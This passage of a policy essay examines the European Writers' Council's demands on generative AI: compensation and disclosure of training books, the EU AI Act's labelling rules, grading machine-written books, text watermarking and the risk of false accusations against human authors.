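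The settlement also does not set a licence fee. Owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training, but kept any claims over what its models produce and over its conduct from 25 August 2025. In George's terms, one company has paid something for input, but the market damage is still unresolved. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys one copy of each book owes its author nothing more, so the case gives little support to her broader claim that training itself requires payment.

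### From shutdown to disclosure

In 2023 George and Hansen wanted money, but they also called for a "clean slate", meaning the immediate shutdown of generative AI applications built on works used in breach of copyright or personal rights.

The demand for a shutdown is missing from the later lists. The Oslo resolution and George's speech in 2025 called on politicians to hold companies accountable, make them disclose every title and make them pay. The EWC's eight demands of July 2026 begin with remedies and liability for AI providers, deployers and "collectors", and its September priorities are similar. The EWC has not publicly renounced the idea of a shutdown, and it still cites the 2023 analysis. It has not explained the change either, though switching a system off is in obvious tension with collecting fees from it.

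The Munich ruling against OpenAI has since given the shutdown demand some legal support. If a model contains infringing copies, as in that case, the ordinary remedy of destroying such copies could in principle extend to the model. A judge would still have to find destroying the model proportionate, which is unlikely when the copied works are a tiny part of it.

Disclosure is the third of the eight demands, but in practice it has to come first. An author who does not know that a company used their book cannot sue over it, negotiate a price or check whether an opt-out worked. In the Anthropic case, a list of titles helped the administrator reach potential owners of 99.5 per cent of the listed works, and most of them filed claims. The American authors could use a procedure that makes defendants hand over internal documents before trial, whereas European courts usually order defendants to hand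 over much less.

According to the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template, which the Commission published on 24 July 2025 and which took effect on 2 August. In the European Writers' Council's *EWC's Position* (2025), Nicole Pfister Fetz objected that the template "actively prevents" authors from enforcing their rights because it does not require providers to document individual titles.

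"Prevents" is too strong, because if a summary names Books3, anyone can look up which books it contains. But a company can describe a privately acquired collection of books in general terms, and the template is then useless to an author trying to find a title. A title list is feasible, at least for books, which mostly have ISBNs. The settlement required one with nearly half a million entries.

The EWC found two further gaps in the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Its drafters dropped a duty to assess the legality of datasets obtained from third parties, although pirated collections can pass between developers this way. They also limited the ban on piracy sites to those operating on a "commercial scale", so the others, in the EWC's words, "seem to be 'permitted'". That worry is overstated, since a code of practice cannot remove the directive's requirement of lawful access. The delay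 in enforcement matters more, because the Commission's AI Office can enforce the Act's rules against older models only from August 2027, and those models are the most likely to have been trained on the disputed collections.

### A share of turnover

An early draft of Parliament's copyright report suggested a simpler remedy, in which AI companies would pay 5 to 7 per cent of their turnover to compensate for past use. The EWC welcomed the idea as "an important line in the sand" but thought the sum too small. It is too small by the EWC's own valuation of 432 billion euros, since AI companies would need a turnover of about 6.2 trillion euros to raise that much at 7 per cent.

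Dividing the money would be even harder. A poet, a textbook writer and a crime novelist would each want a different formula, and a collecting society would have to guess at the shares unless it knew which works a company had used, when and for what. The EWC therefore says a lump sum can work only with full transparency.

The EWC also worries that governments and companies would treat a lump sum as making the past use legal. Careful drafting can prevent this in a private settlement. Anthropic's payment covers listed works and past conduct, and gives the company no permission for future use. A levy imposed by law is riskier for authors, because European copyright levies, such as those VG WORT collects, usually accompany a legal permission. A legislature that set a levy on AI training could easily include such a permission, creating the statutory licence that George rejects. The EWC is right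 to distinguish payment from permission, though it has not proposed wording that would secure the distinction.

### Suing from Europe

Copyright is territorial, so a German court normally applies German law to copying in Germany. If a company downloaded a German novel and trained on it in California, the author may have to sue under American law. The European Writers' Council's *When ART rules* (2026) welcomes the European Parliament's view that EU copyright law should apply to every generative system on the European market, wherever its developer trained it. It also welcomes the proposed presumption of use, which would ease the problem of proof. Neither proposal is law yet. For now, an author has a better chance in Europe if the model has memorised the book and reproduces it there.

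George also writes that class actions are difficult to pursue in Europe and that individual authors cannot afford to sue. The EU's rules on representative actions do not help, because they protect consumers, and an author suing over a licence fee is not a consumer. A collecting society can sue over rights it manages, as GEMA did for its songwriters. Book authors are worse placed because their societies manage only secondary rights.

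### Taking a book out of a model

An author who wins a case may still be unable to have the book removed from the model. The EWC maintains that "unlearning" is "not possible" in a system already in operation. Removal is difficult because every text in the dataset adjusts the same parameters, so an engineer cannot simply delete one novel's share. The reliable way to remove a book's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper methods that weaken a model's recall of a text, but it is hard to verify that nothing remains. A developer can also filter the output to stop users from seeing passages from the book, but this does not change the parameters.

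The EWC goes further and says that every new model is trained on the same works as the previous one. Developers often reuse their datasets, but they can drop a pirated collection, or replace it with scans of books they have bought, as Anthropic did.

Once a model is in use, an author's refusal comes too late unless a court orders the company to retrain or withdraw the model. George's 2023 demand would have given that refusal some effect. Under the later demands, the author would learn that the company had used the book and would be paid for it, but the model would stay in use.

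## Labelling books written by machines

People sell some of the text that models produce as books, and George wants those books labelled. The fullest version of this demand is in the September 2026 submission she co-signed, in which the European Writers' Council asks for a label that people can read before they buy and a mark in the file that software can read. Both should stay with the text from the model to the shop, through every new prompt and change of file format. Online platforms would have to show the label, and novels and poems would not be exempt.

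The European Writers' Council made a narrower request on 23 April 2025, jointly with the translators' federation CEATL and the Federation of European Publishers. Their statement, *A CALL FOR TRANSPARENCY REGARDING AI GENERATED BOOKS* (2025), complains of an influx of "fully AI-generated books" and asks for a robust way to tell them from books written by people. It says little about books that people and machines make together, which probably made it easier for publishers to sign, since some of them now use AI for covers and translations.

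### A grade for a book

The label would be graded. In September the European Writers' Council (EWC) likened it to "an energy diagnostic score" that would also tell buyers what kind of technology the maker used. On 16 October the EWC demanded a "Nutri-Score" for the whole AI value chain, in a statement listed on its *JOINT STATEMENTS* page. Nutri-Score is the coloured letter, from A to E, on food packaging in several European countries.

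The September submission does not say what a book's grade would measure. A fridge's grade depends on the electricity it uses, and a yoghurt's on a formula that weighs sugar, salt and saturated fat against fibre and protein. Grading books by their share of machine-written words, the most obvious measure, would give the top grade to a novel whose plot and characters came from a chatbot, as long as a person wrote the sentences.

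The October title, "From Input to Output", also refers to the works used to build the model, so a reader could not tell from a single letter whether a poor grade meant that a machine wrote the novel or that the developer had used pirated books. A list of who or what wrote the text, translated it and made the cover would be more useful.

### What the label is for

The EWC's first reason is that readers should know what they are buying. Someone who pays the price of a human-written novel for a book has a fair complaint if the seller hid that a chatbot wrote it, even if they enjoyed reading it.

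The EWC also argues for labelling on grounds of fair competition, but a label would do less for that aim. A seller who can produce a book in an afternoon would still have a cost advantage, and the label would help writers only if enough readers preferred human books once they could identify them. The EWC says, without naming a source, that in five years translators in the five larger book markets have lost a third of their commissions and illustrators have lost a quarter. A label would not bring much of that work back directly, because the publishers who stopped commissioning it already know what they are using instead.

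The argument from public money is better. Authors in many European countries receive payments for library loans and a share of copying levies, and they compete for prizes and grants. Books may also benefit from reduced VAT and fixed prices. The EWC reports that some of this money is already being claimed for machine-made books and translations, although it gives no amounts. Copyright protects only human creation, so a purely machine-written book has no good claim to an author's levy. A collecting society needs reliable metadata to enforce that, and a prize jury needs a declaration from the entrant, but neither needs a label on the cover.

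Finally, the EWC wants authors to be able to prove that a human wrote their work. A label on machine-made books cannot prove this, because an unlabelled book may be human-written or its seller may have lied. Writers' organisations have therefore started labelling books written by humans. Britain's Society of Authors offers a "human authored" logo that authors and publishers can download (Waring, *Should we label books as written by humans?*, 2026). The Writers' Union of Canada has opened a similar scheme to its almost 3,000 members (Entangled Text, *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels*, 2026). George had imagined such a seal in 2021, but the EWC now resents that authors may have to "defend the norm".

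### How many fake books there are

The EWC's figures are weak, though the problem behind them is real. It says that at peak times 80 of the 100 bestsellers in Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, are AI editions. The figure has no footnote of its own, but the paragraph cites a 2023 Vice article about AI-generated nonsense on Amazon's bestseller lists. Vice reported that the independent author Caitlyn Lynch could find only 19 genuine books in the top 100 for young adult contemporary romance. The EWC's 80 very likely comes from the remaining 81. If so, the EWC has applied one writer's three-year-old count of a single sub-genre to Kindle bestsellers in general.

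The claim about new e-books is even less well supported. The submission says in one place that "it is thought" machines generate half of new titles, and in another that nearly every second one "is presumed" to come from a chatbot, without saying who thinks or presumes this. Amazon could supply a rough figure, because since 2023 it has asked self-publishers to declare AI-generated text, images and translations when they upload a book, but it does not share those declarations with readers. Even a correct figure would count titles rather than sales, and many self-published titles sell hardly any copies.

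Fake books can cost authors money even if nobody reads them. Amazon pays some self-published authors from a shared pool according to the number of pages read. Suppose the pool is 1 million euros and people read 100 million pages, so each page earns 1 cent. If bots then "read" another 25 million pages of fake books, each page earns 0.8 cents and every honest author loses a fifth of that income. The EWC describes this kind of fraud, in which click farms also push the books up the bestseller lists. Labels would not stop it, because bots can page through a labelled book just as easily. Labels also would not stop sellers from publishing fake books under real authors' names, which the EWC also reports. Amazon would have to close the accounts used for these abuses.

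### What Article 50 requires

The AI Act already imposes two labelling duties. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output, whether a poem or a news report, so that machines can detect it. There are exceptions, such as for tools that only help with standard editing. Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who use such a system professionally, to disclose the use of AI in deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video, and in text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They need not label the text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

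These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code, published on 10 June, is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are also final. By 9 September, 83 providers and 152 deployers had signed the code, according to Locize's *The EU AI Act transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

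| Book | Must the provider mark the output? | Does Article 50 require a label for readers? | Would the EWC require one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel written by a chatbot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot's guide to an election, unreviewed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same guide, reviewed by a publisher that takes responsibility | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human novel with an AI cover | Yes, for the image | Only if the image is a deepfake | Probably, for the cover |

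The EWC is not quite right to blame the code for exempting "fictional" and "poetic" output. The Act's special rule for fiction softens the duty to label deepfakes. A chatbot's novel escapes the rule on text because it is not published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. On 25 October the EWC and CEATL issued a joint statement on the guidelines and the code, "Exemptions should not swallow the rule", which the EWC's *NEWSROOM* introduces as a call for "effective regulation". But the code cannot add duties to the Act, and guidelines can only interpret it, so the EWC needs new legislation to get its label on novels.

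Covering Amazon as well would require legislation. The EWC recognises that a shop that only sells a chatbot's novel is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system that wrote it.

Broadcasters and advertising sales houses, by contrast, want less labelling. In June 2026 they objected to the draft guidelines, warning in egta's *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines* of "systemic over-labelling" if the deepfake rules covered clearly fictitious content. That objection is sensible for labels meant to stop people from believing false things about the world, since readers know that the events in a novel are invented. The EWC is worried instead that readers will wrongly believe a person wrote the book, which can happen however fanciful the plot. Whether the law should protect readers from that mistake is a consumer policy question that the AI Act mostly does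 not address.

### Books that are partly machine-made

George has debated AI and writing in print with Hannes Bajohr, a German writer and literary scholar whose 2023 novel *(Berlin, Miami)* is a useful test of the label. Bajohr generated the text with an existing language model that he had trained further on contemporary novels, and he has been open about the method. Under the 2025 joint statement, machine-made text of this kind would not be art, because "works of art are solely created by human beings". A label could leave that question open and still tell buyers what they need to know, for example with the wording "Text generated by a language model under the direction of Hannes Bajohr". A prize jury would have a harder time, because it must decide whether the book is eligible.

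Ordinary AI assistance is harder to classify than an open experiment. The Canadian scheme lets authors use AI for research and outlining and still call the book human authored. The EWC complains about writers having to work from a "ChatGPT-made 'exposé'", or synopsis, for a novel. A novel written this way might well qualify for the Canadian label, even though the EWC considers such work degrading. Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure. A contract can require more detail than would fit on a cover, but the details go to the publisher and not to the reader.

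Machine translation that a person has edited is better described than graded. A good editor may rewrite most of the sentences or correct only a handful, often for a lower fee than a translator would earn. The label "Machine translation, edited by [name]" would be accurate in both cases, though it wouldn't show how much work the editor did. Amazon labels books translated with its own Kindle Translate service, so the EWC's statement that the company "refuses to label AI output" is too sweeping. These labels also show that a shop can display such information when it chooses to.

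The EWC reports that publishers increasingly use AI-generated covers and make authors pay if they want a human artist. Some readers then assume that a machine wrote the book too. A label that gave the whole book a single poor grade would confirm that suspicion and could harm the author. A line naming the cover as the only AI-generated part would correct the mistake.

### Removing the mark, or never adding it

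The EWC is concerned that the code relies heavily on watermarking, which it calls "easily erasable" in text. One common method uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into two halves, with a new division for each token. The software nudges the model towards words in the favoured half. Ordinary text takes about half its tokens from the favoured side, so anyone with the key can test a passage of *n* tokens, *g* of them favoured, by calculating:

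z = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

If 600 tokens out of 1,000 are favoured, z is about 6.3, a result that chance would produce less than once in a billion passages. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, a share of just 51 per cent gives the same score. A watermark in a book can therefore survive a good deal of editing that would erase it from a short article. The EWC's "easily" is too strong for someone who changes a few words per page, but fair for someone who has a second, unmarked model rewrite the whole text, or who uses an open model and switches the watermark off.

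The EWC proposes combining watermarks with detection software and certificates of provenance. Detectors that judge style, without a watermark key, are risky when most books are written by people. Suppose a prize receives 1,000 entries, 20 of them machine-written, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the human ones. It will flag 18 machine-written books and about 20 human ones, so more than half of the flagged books will have been written by people.

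Dishonest sellers will not label their books voluntarily, which is why the EWC wants to make platforms responsible. Amazon, unlike a reader, can see when an account uploads dozens of titles a month, and it can punish a false declaration. But a company facing fines for every unlabelled machine-made book would have good reason to flag doubtful ones, including some written by people.

The European Writers' Council says wrongly suspected authors have already lost prizes, reputation and contracts, and that accusations increasingly fall on people of colour and "own voice" authors, who write about groups they belong to. It gives no figures or named cases. In a well-known disputed case, Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* from future publication over suspected AI use. Waring reports that Ballard denies using AI to write it.

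An accused author can produce dated drafts, notes and correspondence with an editor, though someone who writes alone and overwrites old files may have little to show. Any rule requiring labels should therefore make the accuser give evidence and allow the author to appeal before a shop changes a label or a publisher cancels a book. The EWC says authors deserve protection from false claims, but in its September submission it proposes mediation only for authors who refuse AI uses of their work, and no procedure for those wrongly accused of using AI.
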